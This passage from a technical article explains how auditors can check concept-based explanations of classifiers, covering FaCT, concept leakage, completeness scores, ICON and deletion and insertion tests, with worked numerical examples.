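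Another way to avoid the problem is to build a network whose sums stay exact at every layer. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) combines two components to do this. One is a B-cos network, an image classifier designed so that all its layers together amount to multiplying the picture by one table of weights. The table changes from picture to picture but is known exactly for each one.

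The other component is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that sits between two layers and has a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 features. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction of the representation, so anything it fails to capture never reaches the output. The features' contributions therefore add up to the logit with no residual, even when the SAE is in an early layer. In one example, an early-layer feature for yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit for "school bus". The method can also trace a feature back to the pixels that activated it, or to features in earlier layers.

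Adding an SAE to the B-cos networks reduced their accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories of photographs, the loss was under 3 per cent for three network designs and for early, middle and late layers. On a benchmark of bird species, it was under 1 per cent in the layers where consistency improved most clearly.

The researchers introduced a consistency score, the C²-score, to measure whether a feature picks out the same thing each time. For each picture that activates a feature, they take the pixels responsible and obtain their representation from DINOv2, a separate image model. The score is the average similarity of these representations across pictures, minus the value for a feature that highlights places at random. In a late layer of a ResNet-50, FaCT's features averaged 0.37, against 0.09 for the channels of the plain B-cos network. Because the score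 depends on what DINOv2 represents as similar, the researchers checked it against people's judgements.

In that study, 38 volunteers rated sets of ten pictures from 1 to 5 for how clearly each set showed a single concept. They found FaCT's features much easier to interpret than the channels. Highlighting the responsible pixels raised the ratings further, by about half a point for early-layer features. Every participant's ratings of late-layer features correlated positively with the consistency score, and for 20 of the 38 the correlation was strong (above 0.7).

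Features shared between classes help explain why a model confuses them. When a FaCT model labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", features for balls, jerseys and bare limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits. A method that finds concepts separately for each class, such as CRAFT, can list similar concepts for both classes without showing that the network uses the same concept for both.

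A model with no residual can still contain a part that nobody understands. In early layers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a small set of features that were active in every image and contributed to every decision. Deleting these features made accuracy collapse. They suspect that the features store the average representation, which the SAE needs to reconstruct anything. An auditor would learn little from such a feature, even if its contribution were exact. It is much like MCD's residual, except that it appears on the list of concepts.

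A concept's exact contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. If a feature contributes 2 points to the score, deleting it may lower the score by more or less than 2, because the table of weights changes with the representation. FaCT explains only FaCT models, so a hospital that has bought an ordinary classifier can't use it to find out what that classifier does.

### When concept values carry extra information

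Strict concept bottleneck models also have no residual, because they predict the class from the concept values alone. But those values, which run from 0 to 1, can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as concept leakage.

If two bird species both have green wings and hooked beaks, a model with only these concepts shouldn't be able to tell them apart. But if the developer trains the whole network to predict species as well as concepts, it may learn to give "green wings" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.98 for the other. Both values correctly indicate green wings, and the final stage can use the difference to identify the species. The explanation will attribute the prediction to the wings, even though the network may have distinguished the species by their usual perch or anything else in the picture.

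Some designs leave more room for hidden information. Kůr and colleagues note that in several of the original variants, the final stage receives each concept's raw score before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Values of 0.99 and 0.999 look the same to a reader, but their raw scores are about 4.6 and 6.9. Versions that pass on several numbers for each concept leave even more room.

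Leakage can hide what an auditor is looking for. For example, a chest X-ray model's value for "fluid in the lungs" might be slightly higher for scans from one hospital. The model could then use the hospital to make its diagnosis, even though the hospital would not be on the list of concepts and the concepts' contributions would add up exactly to the model's output. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite several studies that found the explanations of concept bottleneck models unfaithful, and they point out that the part of the network that computes the concept values remains as opaque as before.

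A simple check is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and rerun the final stage. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was using the fractional part of the values. That could be harmless, since 0.6 may reflect real doubt about a wing half hidden by a branch. A more informative check uses only pictures that people have given identical concept labels. If the concept values still predict the species, or the hospital, within that group, they contain information that is missing from the labels.

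## How is coverage scored, and when does a high score mislead?

An exact sum doesn't show how much the named concepts account for, so researchers have devised separate scores for coverage. One measures how often the right answer can be recovered from the concept values alone. Another compares the concepts with the weights of the network's final layer. A third group of scores measures how much the model's outputs change when researchers replace its representation with one rebuilt from the concepts. An explanation can score well on any of these and still omit whatever decided a particular patient's diagnosis.

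### Recovering the right answer

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) score a set of concepts by how much accuracy the model keeps when it can use only those concepts. They replace each input's internal representation with its concept values, which measure how strongly each concept is present. They then train a small network to turn those values back into a full representation, and run the model's remaining layers on the result.

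completeness score = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) ÷ (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

In symbols, η = (a_c − a_r) / (a_f − a_r). Here a_c is the best accuracy any such rebuilding network could reach, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and a_f is the accuracy of the original model. The researchers can't try every network, so they train one with 500 hidden units. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they support the same accuracy as the full representation.

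They tried this on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with about 90 per cent accuracy. Their method found four concepts, each a direction that responds to certain ten-word fragments. The fragments closest to one concept often contained "worst", and those closest to another often contained "excellent". Together the four concepts scored 0.97. Since guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, the concept values alone must have given about 88.8 per cent.

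The researchers also added fragments typical of each concept to the end of the test reviews. The model's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with fragments from the "worst" concept and rose to 0.678 with those from the "excellent" one. This confirms that such phrases affect the output, although the scores of any working model of film reviews would shift in roughly the same way.

Scoring the whole set of concepts at once can capture information that they carry only in combination, which scoring them one by one would miss. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model. Its input is ten switches, each on or off with equal probability, and it answers "yes" when an odd number of them are on (the XOR function). Someone who knows nine of the switches still has only an even chance of predicting the answer, because the tenth can reverse it. If each switch is a concept, any nine concepts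 together therefore score 0, and all ten score 1.

No switch predicts anything on its own here, so a method that tests them separately could dismiss them all. The score also isn't the share of relevant concepts that the analyst has found, because a low score can mean either that the list is nearly useless or that it lacks one item.

### The right answers are not the model's answers

The formula compares two accuracies, both measured against the true labels. It never compares the concept-based predictions with the model's own predictions, and two predictors can be equally accurate while making different mistakes.

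Suppose a model misreads 1,000 of 10,000 scans, and all the misread scans come from one hospital. The predictions from the concept values are also wrong on 1,000 scans, all from another hospital. Both sets of predictions are 90 per cent accurate, so the completeness score is exactly 1, but they disagree on 2,000 scans, a fifth of the total.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that the accuracy of two models limits how much they can disagree, and that two very accurate models cannot disagree much. Within that limit, accuracy does little to determine how much they disagree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that two models that are each 90 per cent accurate and make independent mistakes agree on at least 81 per cent of inputs by chance alone.

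The same arithmetic applies to the film reviews. If the model is wrong on 10 per cent of reviews and the concept-based predictions are wrong on 11.2 per cent, the score is 0.97, but the two sets of predictions could disagree on anywhere from about 1 to 21 per cent of reviews.

This problem is worse because Yeh and colleagues train the rebuilding network to predict the true labels, so the score rises when the network is right where the model is wrong. If this happens often enough, the score can exceed 1. An explanation that corrects the model's mistakes is inaccurate in the cases that matter most to an auditor.

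The remedy is to count how often the two sets of predictions agree. Kůr and colleagues make the same change to their measure, which assesses how well the concepts recover the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct.

### Comparing the concepts with the weights

The score that Vielhaben and colleagues use with MCD applies when the last stage is linear, and it requires neither labels nor test inputs. They split the class weights w into a part within the directions the concepts span and a part, w⊥, in the residual.

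completeness score = 1 − (squared length of the residual's weights ÷ squared length of all the weights)

or η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|². The score is 1 if the class weights lie entirely within the concepts' directions and 0 if they lie entirely outside them.

Researchers have so far used the score mainly to decide how many concepts to extract and to compare networks. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.89 and Swin-T, a vision transformer, scored 0.84. A second ResNet-50, trained with a newer procedure, scored only 0.49. Averaged over ten classes, the newer ResNet-50 scored lower with 30 concepts than the standard one did with three. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign that the new training procedure gave the network a richer set of features. It also means that an auditor may need far more concepts for one version of a product than were adequate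 for the previous version.

The weights show how strongly the network would react to something in the residual, but not how much of it a given picture contains. In the toy police-van network, the weights are 3, 4 and 1, so their squares add up to 26. The residual accounts for 1 of that 26, so the score is 25/26, or 0.96. Yet picture B got 5 of its 5.7 points from the residual, because its third number was unusually large. The score can't reflect this, since it is the same for every picture.

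The completeness score also depends on the units in which the network stores its numbers. Suppose a developer rewrites the toy network so that the third number is ten times smaller and its weight is ten times larger. Every picture still receives the same score, but the squared weights are now 9, 16 and 100, and the completeness score falls from 0.96 to 0.20. Rescaling the original network by the same factor in the other direction would raise it above 0.999. In many networks a developer can rescale this way without changing any output, so a buyer shouldn't accept a minimum completeness score as a contractual guarantee.

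As a baseline, a random subspace has an expected score equal to its number of dimensions divided by the total number of dimensions. In the newer ResNet-50, the MCD concepts that reached 0.5 had roughly 212 of the 2,048 dimensions between them. A random subspace of that size would score about 0.10, so MCD's concepts are much better aligned with the weights than expected by chance.

### Running the model on the rebuilt representation

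Kůr and colleagues define three errors and prove that they come in a fixed order. The method must be able to rebuild the representation from the concept values, as ICE and sparse autoencoders do.

- Reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original representation and the rebuilt one.
- Fidelity error is the typical distance between the model's output and the output it gives when the rest of the network runs on the rebuilt representation.
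- Model completeness error is the typical distance between the model's output and the best prediction of it that any function could make from the concept values.

"Typical" here means the root mean square, so the analyst squares the distances, averages them over the inputs and takes the square root. The result is

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is a sensitivity constant. If the representation moves by some distance, the output moves by at most L times that distance.

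The left-hand inequality holds because rebuilding the representation and running the rest of the network is one way to predict the output from the concept values, and the best way can't be worse. For the right-hand inequality, the original and rebuilt outputs come from applying the same final layers to two representations, so by the definition of L they differ by at most L times the distance between the representations. This holds for every input, so it also holds for the root mean square.

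Pictures A and B from the toy network show how far apart the three quantities can be. Rebuilding them from livery and blue lights alone loses 0.5 from the third number in picture A and 5 in picture B, so the reconstruction error is 3.55. The third number has a weight of 1, so the fidelity error is also 3.55. The network's sensitivity constant is the length of its weight list, √26 (about 5.1), and multiplying the reconstruction error by it gives an upper bound of 18.1. The model completeness error is 0, because a function could use a lookup table to return 10.5 for livery 2 and blue lights 1, and 5.7 for livery 0.1 and blue lights 0.1.

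Here the bound is five times the true error, because L is set by the network's most sensitive direction and the actual loss was in a direction with a small weight. Kůr and colleagues found a similar gap in a real network. Using a ResNet-50 and 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, they fitted concepts on half the photographs and measured the errors on the other half. They repeated this with three random samples, five ways of extracting concepts, and 5, 25 or 50 concepts.

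All the bounds held. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth one stage earlier, at the grid of 49 locations. These ratios hardly depended on the method or the number of concepts. The reconstruction errors mostly lay in directions that the final layer is insensitive to. At the earlier stage, errors at different locations also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them.

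A small reconstruction error guarantees a small fidelity error, but the fidelity error can also be small when the reconstruction error is large. An auditor with access to the network should measure the fidelity error directly, which takes one extra run of the final layers for each input.

The guarantee also does not mean that the error is small. In the same experiment, explanations from the four methods that rebuild the representation linearly satisfied every inequality, but their fidelity error on the predicted class's score was typically about 6 points.

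The researchers could only estimate an upper bound on the model completeness error, because nobody can try every possible function. They fitted alternative final stages to the concept values, and the best of these reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent. So on new pictures, the network's own final layers used the concepts nearly as well as any alternative the researchers trained.

### When the contributions miss as well

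Fidelity error covers only the gap between the original model and the rebuilt one. The contributions may also fail to add up to the rebuilt model's output, and Kůr and colleagues call this gap the additivity error. The attribution error is the total gap between the original model's output and the sum of the contributions plus the baseline.

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

This is the triangle inequality. Going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

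The additivity error vanishes when the path from concept values to output is affine, meaning that the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values:

rebuilt output = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Adding concept 1 alone and removing it from the full set both change this output by a₁v₁, whatever else is in the picture. Multiplying the concept's value, v₁, by the output's sensitivity to it, a₁, also gives a₁v₁. The contributions and b therefore add up exactly to the rebuilt output, so all 5 points missing from picture B's explanation are fidelity error.

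When the path isn't affine, Kůr and colleagues can still bound the additivity error using the function's curvature and the size of the concept values. In their test with a nonlinear decoder, the bound was roughly 1,700 to 2,700 points, while the measured errors never exceeded 4.5. That is too loose to help an auditor, who would again have to measure the error directly.

The same test gives a reason not to rely on fidelity alone in nonlinear cases. When the team increased the number of concepts from 5 to 50, the rebuilt model came closer to the original. But the contributions calculated by adding one concept at a time came hardly any closer to the original score, because the additivity error grew.

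### A random direction with a perfect score

The definition of model completeness error lets any function turn concept values into outputs. On a finite dataset, this gives even a meaningless concept a perfect score. Kůr and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their definition.

Take 10,000 scans and draw one direction at random. The concept value of each scan is how far its representation extends in that direction. For a direction u, scans i and j have the same value only if

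u · (representation i − representation j) = 0

which means that u is at an exact right angle to the difference between the two representations. For scans with different representations, a randomly drawn direction has zero probability of meeting this condition. There are just under 50 million pairs of scans, and since that number is finite, the probability that any of these pairs share a value is also zero.

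The random concept therefore gives every scan its own value, much like a serial number. A function can look up the serial number and return whatever output the model gave for that scan. Its error is zero, so one random direction has a model completeness error of zero on this dataset. (Scans with identical representations share a serial number, but the model gives them the same output anyway.)

The inequality still holds in this case, but it only puts an upper bound on a quantity that is already zero. Measuring fidelity error reveals the trick, because the analyst can no longer use the lookup table and has to rebuild the full representation from a single random value, then pass the result through the network's own final layers.

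A lookup table also fails on new scans, because it has no entry for them. The function could use the entry with the nearest serial number, but scans with neighbouring values on a random direction may have almost nothing else in common. An auditor should therefore fit any function on one set of inputs and score it on another, as Kůr and colleagues did when they estimated model completeness error.

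An explanation made of enough meaningless concepts will pass even a strict test on new inputs. For example, simple arithmetic can exactly recover a representation with 2,048 numbers from its values along 2,048 random directions, and this works just as well for new scans.

Something similar happens in practice with fewer concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports a test on a bird-species benchmark, in which classifiers used lists of phrases to identify the birds in pictures. The language model GPT-3 wrote the phrases in one list, and those in another were each one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random list gave the same accuracy as GPT-3's descriptions, but its accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

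These classifiers predicted from the phrases directly and did not explain an existing model, but the same lesson applies to coverage. A coverage score means little until the auditor knows what the same number of random directions would score with the same function and test inputs. For example, *CEBaB* (2022) applied the score of Yeh and colleagues to language models that process restaurant reviews. The concepts of food, service, ambiance and noise scored above 0.9 for every model. A reader would need the score of four random directions to judge how impressive that is.

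### Putting the scores to the test

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, used random concepts to test the scores themselves. They started with an explanation that is perfect by construction, the weights of the network's own final layer. They then kept the concept directions but randomised the importance of each, and finally randomised the directions too. A sound score should get worse at each step.

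They applied this check to a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into the categories of Caltech-101, an object recognition benchmark, and compared three ways of turning an explanation into a prediction. Two follow earlier work, one by Yeh and colleagues and one in ICE. The third, their own, scores each class by multiplying each concept's value by its importance and adding up the results. The table shows the percentage of predictions from each method that matched the model's top class.

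| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues' network | ICE's reconstruction | Kumar and Ahuja's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final layer's own weights | 9.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Same directions, random importance | 9.0 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Random directions and importance | 97.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

When coverage was measured with the network of Yeh and colleagues, random concepts got an almost perfect score, while the perfect explanation scored very poorly. The perfect explanation contains everything the final layer needs, so a good rebuilding network must exist, but training did not find it. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the network with a different objective, both explanations scored about 6 per cent. A score that depends on a trained component therefore partly measures how well the training went. ICE's reconstruction has a different flaw because it ignores the importance values. An explanation could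 rank the concepts at random without lowering its score.

Their remedy is to restrict the function as far as possible. They argue that the function represents the calculation a reader must do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction, so a function with a million trained parameters makes the explanation look more useful to a human reader than it is. This is a good argument if the score is meant to measure what a person can learn from the explanation. If the auditor wants to know what the model does with the concepts, the model's own final layers are a better choice, and they rule out a lookup table just as a restricted function does. Kůr and colleagues use these layers for fidelity error.

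The table also shows that their own score can mislead. With random importance values, the weighted sum still picked the model's top class 97.5 per cent of the time, but on average 86 per cent of the total probability would have had to move to a different class to match the model. Kumar and Ahuja therefore measure errors across all the classes.

By that measure, they judged none of seven existing methods faithful when each used five concepts per class. HU-MCD's explanations matched the model's top class for 99.7 per cent of pictures but misplaced 38 per cent of the probability. A sparse autoencoder did best, misplacing about 20 per cent. On a model that estimates age from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

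Kumar and Ahuja's test is somewhat harsh on certain methods. They left out MCD's residual because it can't be shown to a user as a concept. That is right for measuring coverage, but it doesn't contradict the claim that MCD's parts add up exactly. CRAFT's unsigned Sobol indices were never meant as weights in a class score. Most of the methods also find each class's concepts from pictures of that class, but the test applies those concepts to pictures of every other class.

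When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and even their gains levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number at which gains level off, instead of the arbitrary 10 or 25 used in earlier work.

### Counting the decisions that survive

A hospital acts on decisions, so an auditor also needs to know how many of them the named concepts can account for. The most direct way to find out is to remove the residual from each representation, run the final layers again and count:

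decision coverage = inputs with the same decision after removal ÷ all inputs

Suppose the toy network calls a picture "police van" when its score is above 2. Without the residual, picture A's score falls from 10.5 to 10, so the decision stays the same. Picture B's score falls from 5.7 to 0.7, so the decision flips. Decision coverage is therefore one half, although the coverage score based on the weights was 0.96.

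Decision coverage can also mislead. With a threshold of 0.5, picture B would still be classified as a police van with 0.7 points, and decision coverage would be 100 per cent, even though most of B's original score came from the residual. The auditor therefore still needs to know the size of the residual for each decision.

The result also depends on how the auditor removes the residual. Setting it to zero tests whether the named concepts are enough to produce the decision on their own. But real pictures may never have a residual of zero, and a network can give odd outputs for representations unlike any it has processed. The auditor could instead replace each residual with the average one. In the toy network that average is 2.75, which brings picture B to 3.45, and the decision no longer flips. This version tests whether differences in the residual between pictures change decisions, so it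 better fits a claim about differences between patients, such as "the model does not rely on the patient's sex". Either version is defensible if the auditor chooses it before seeing the results and states it in the report.

High decision coverage is easy to reach when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. If the model declares 9,500 of 10,000 patients healthy, an explanation that uses no concepts and always predicts "healthy" reproduces 95 per cent of its decisions. An explanation that reproduces 97 per cent covers only two of the remaining five percentage points. The auditor can correct for this in the way Yeh and colleagues correct for chance, by subtracting 95 from both 97 and 100 and dividing the first result by the second, which gives a score of 0.4.

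If a developer reports only a fidelity error, an auditor can still use it to calculate the maximum number of badly explained decisions. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of inputs with an error above t is at most (fidelity error ÷ t)². For a risk score from 0 to 1 and a fidelity error of 0.01, the explanation can be off by more than 0.1 on at most 1 per cent of the scans in the test set. In a set of 10,000 scans, that is up to 100 patients, who could all be from one hospital.

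## How can an auditor tell the concepts a model uses from those it merely encodes?

A list of concepts can have a high coverage score and still include some that the model does not use. Linear probes and CAVs, the usual tools for scoring single concepts, often rank such concepts near the top, usually because of a flaw in the auditing dataset.

Suppose an auditor tests a skin-cancer classifier on 200 labelled pictures, half of them melanomas. A ruler appears in 80 of the 100 melanoma pictures and in 20 of the 100 others, perhaps because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. The classifier detects melanoma perfectly, and nothing in its representation responds to rulers. A probe can still learn to predict a ruler whenever the representation indicates melanoma. It will be right about 80 per cent of the pictures, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If rulers were equally common in both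 groups, the same probe would do no better than guessing, even though the classifier would be unchanged.

A CAV can also mislead the auditor, even though its score depends on whether the model's output changes when the representation moves in the concept's direction, because that direction comes from the same 200 pictures. Suppose the representation has two numbers, the first equal to 1 for melanoma and the second equal to 1 for a ruler, and the final layer multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0. A common way to find the ruler direction is to subtract the average representation of pictures without a ruler from the average of those with one. If the melanoma number averages 0.8 with a ruler and 0.2 without, the direction is (0.6, 1). A step along it raises the melanoma score by 3 points, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the model uses rulers.

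Rane and colleagues describe a collection of face photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively in pictures of men. The CAVs for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator with the necktie direction also produces moustaches. Statisticians call the general problem omitted-variable bias, in which an analyst credits one variable with the effect of a correlated variable left out of the analysis.

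### Sharing the credit

Rane and colleagues' ICON decomposition scores all the concepts together, along with the outcome the model is meant to predict. It works on one layer at a time and divides up the layer's variance, which is how much its values vary across the auditing dataset.

ICON starts with two tables, each with one row per picture. Table H holds the layer's representation, and table C holds the concept labels and the outcome. ICON rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that age in years and a yes-or-no label count equally.

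A statistical technique called partial least squares then looks for patterns that the two tables share. It chooses a list of weights u for the columns of H and a list v for the columns of C, each of length 1, to maximise

covariance(H·u, C·v)

The technique finds a mixture of the layer's numbers and a mixture of the concepts that rise and fall together as strongly as possible. The concept mixture might be mostly melanoma with some ruler. The technique then subtracts from each table what that table's mixture accounts for, and looks for the next pair. Because each mixture is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same table, the variances can be added without double counting. ICON stops when a new pair explains less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance between the tables.

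Each concept mixture still has to be broken down into the original concepts. ICON ranks them by their squared weights in the mixture. It predicts the layer's side of the pair from the top concept alone, then from the top two, and so on, and credits each concept only with the improvement it brings. Statisticians call these sequential, or Type I, sums of squares. Finally, ICON adds up each concept's credit over all the pairs and reports whatever is left as unexplained:

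shares of the concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

The 200 pictures show what this achieves. Take a less perfect classifier, whose melanoma score has a correlation of 0.8 with the true diagnosis, and treat that score as the whole representation. Rulers and diagnosis have a correlation of 0.6. If the classifier ignores rulers, its score correlates with them only by way of the diagnosis, at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that one variable explains by itself, so an auditor who scores the two separately gets 64 per cent for the diagnosis and 23 per cent for the ruler. ICON credits the diagnosis first, and the ruler then adds

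(0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6)² ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = 0

ICON therefore gives the diagnosis 64 per cent and the ruler nothing, and leaves 36 per cent unexplained.

### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested the method on simulated pictures in which they controlled every cause. A program drew small images of coloured shapes and generated 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. Two of those 15 also affected the outcome, as a hospital's scanner might. Another 60 concepts had no effect of their own but correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and calculated how much of each layer's variance came from each cause. They then gave ICON and seven other methods the same 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts.

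The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the concepts' true and estimated shares of importance. An error of 0.22 means that the estimate assigns 22 per cent of the importance to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output (logit) | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

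Marginal R² is the share of variance that a concept explains by itself. Partial R² is how much the share explained by the full list of concepts drops when the analyst removes that concept. Partial R² works slightly better than ICON at the output, where there is only one number to explain.

ICON did better mostly because it avoided false positives. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes assigned to the irrelevant concept grew 8 to 12 times, while ICON's grew by at most a fifth. When the researchers supplied all 100 concepts, ICON's error one layer before the output stayed at about 0.20, while the errors of the other methods rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. ICON reached its best accuracy at that layer with only about 250 pictures, and partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it. Needing fewer pictures matters for medical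 audits because hospitals seldom have concept labels for thousands of patients.

The comparison is a little unfair to probes and CAVs. The true answers were shares of variance, the unit ICON uses, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the other methods' error comes from the difference in units.

The simulation also shows why a high ICON score in the middle of a network is not evidence of use. Concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome held 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance two layers before the output, and 1 to 2 per cent at the output. Even a perfectly accurate score would have ranked these concepts highest at the earlier layer. An auditor has to follow a concept through the layers to see whether it remains important at the output.

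For the second test, the researchers trained ten skin-lesion classifiers, with the artificial microscope lens in anywhere from none to 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures. Reliance on the lens accounted for between 0.2 and 7 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent across the ten models.

They then audited the clean model, which had been trained on pictures without the lens, on nine versions of the test pictures. The correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 in the first version to 0.94 in the last. ICON's score for the lens in the last two layers stayed below 1 per cent on every version. The probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent, and two kinds of CAV gave the lens high scores that fluctuated.

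The result was similar for a timestamp that appeared in no training pictures. The researchers added it to test pictures that had the lens and audited a model that did rely on the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1 per cent, while the standard CAV's score for it ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent across versions of the test pictures.

The researchers assumed the right answer was zero because a model can't learn to rely on something absent from its training data. But the model could still react to it. A dark ring around a lesion might change a network's scores even if no training image contained one. Pasting the lens into pictures and comparing the scores would have shown whether it does.

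These percentages also leave out the unexplained variance, which was large. In every hidden layer, the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses together explained about a fifth of the variance or less. At the output, about 55 per cent of the variance was still unexplained for the clean model, and about 42 per cent for the model trained with the lens in 40 per cent of its melanoma pictures.

### What the decomposition can't settle

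ICON's ranking rule is a convention, and it can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the classifier does use rulers, and its score has a correlation of 0.7 with them instead of 0.48. The diagnosis and the ruler together now explain 72 per cent of the variance in the score. ICON credits the diagnosis first, so the diagnosis gets 64 per cent and the ruler 8. If it credited the ruler first, the ruler would get 49 per cent and the diagnosis 23. About 41 per cent of the variance is shared, and the data don't determine which of the two it belongs to.

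Rane and colleagues say they chose the rule to reduce false alarms when screening many concepts. But it favours the outcome over a shortcut that correlates with it, and shortcuts are useful to a model because they correlate with the outcome. The lens models were not a hard test of this, because the pictures used to measure shortcut strength had a lens-melanoma correlation of only 0.30. An auditor can reduce the problem by collecting pictures in which the suspected shortcut and the outcome rarely occur together.

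The method also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. If it encodes a concept nonlinearly, part or all of that concept falls into the unexplained share, along with any concept that nobody supplied. The size of the share can show that something is missing but can't identify it. The researchers advise supplying every labelled concept available, which reduces ICON's accuracy only slightly.

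Finally, ICON can establish that a layer's numbers vary with a concept after allowing for other concepts, but it does not involve changing the concept to see what happens. The researchers recommend following it up with targeted tests, as they did in two brain-imaging studies.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

The most direct test of use is to change the concept and leave the rest alone. Li and colleagues define deletion as the smallest edit to a representation that brings the concept's strength to zero. For a concept with direction v and a representation h, the result is

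edited h = h − (v·h ÷ v·v) × v

In the toy police-van network, the picture (2, 1, 0.5) scored 10.5. Removing livery, whose direction is (1, 0, 0), changes the picture to (0, 1, 0.5) and lowers the score to 4.5. Nothing else changed, so the network uses livery.

Removing a property from a model's representations can suggest that the model doesn't use it, even when a probe can easily read it. Rane and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed such properties from the representations of language models and found that the predictions often stayed the same.

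Researchers have to choose what counts as a change in output, and the choice affects the results. Li and colleagues compared several options on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They either deleted a concept or increased it slightly, then measured the effect on the model's training loss, on all its word probabilities, or on its score for a single word. The resulting concept rankings had an average correlation of around 0.5 (Kendall's τ), which means two tests would typically put one pair of concepts in four in a different order. The team discarded one combination, the effect of a slight increase on the training loss, because its results varied too much between batches of text.

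Vielhaben and colleagues delete concepts from the picture instead of the representation. They rank the concepts in each picture by importance, delete each concept's pixels in that order, and plot accuracy against the fraction of pixels deleted. With a good set of concepts, accuracy should fall steeply, but not all at once after the first deletion. If it does, the first concept probably covers the whole object and explains little.

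Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use deletion and insertion to test a new way of finding concepts. ICE and CRAFT choose their concepts without checking whether the classifier reacts to what they miss. Bhusal's team took pictures of trains that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and rebuilt their representations from CRAFT's concepts. The network then recognised only 40 per cent of them. FACE therefore minimises

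½ × squared reconstruction error + λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the class probabilities for the rebuilt representation are from those for the original, and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how much weight the divergence gets. A small λ improved the concepts on all three datasets in the study, but a very large one made them worse on two.

In the deletion test, the team removed concepts from the representation in order of importance and recorded how fast accuracy fell. In the insertion test, they started from a blank representation, added the most important concepts first and recorded how fast accuracy recovered. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives the results for a ResNet-34 with 25 concepts. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes. The CelebA model sorted pictures of celebrities into four groups, such as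 blond hair or wearing a hat.

| Pictures | Test | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | Deletion | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| COCO | Insertion | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| COCO | Deletion | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| CelebA | Insertion | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | Deletion | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

FACE did best throughout. Insertion scores are high for every method, so deletion scores distinguish the methods better. Neither test measures what the concepts mean. For pictures of people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept highlighted the hair, ICE's the forehead and FACE's the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model actually relies on facial features. That may be right, but recolouring the hair in the photographs would test it more directly. Bhusal and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can understand FACE's concepts.

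On CelebA, a few concepts were enough to restore the right answer, yet deleting the most important ones reduced accuracy much less than on the other datasets. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes, which must explain part of it. A network gives every blank representation the same answer, and with four equally common groups that answer is right a quarter of the time. But the same pattern would appear if several concepts were each enough on their own to produce the right answer.

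### "A or B"

Suppose a chest X-ray model flags a patient as infected whenever it detects one hospital's lettering style (A) or image border (B). All the hospital's X-rays have both.

| Lettering | Border | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | flagged |
| deleted | present | flagged |
| present | deleted | flagged |
| deleted | deleted | not flagged |

Every flag at this hospital depends on the lettering and the border, but an auditor who deletes one at a time sees no change and may report that the model relies on neither. Insertion reveals the dependence, because adding either one alone to a blank representation produces a flag.

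Insertion misses the opposite case, such as the X-ray model that needed both fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, but deletion finds it. An auditor who runs only one of the two tests will therefore miss a rule of the form "A or B" or one of the form "A and B", depending on the test.

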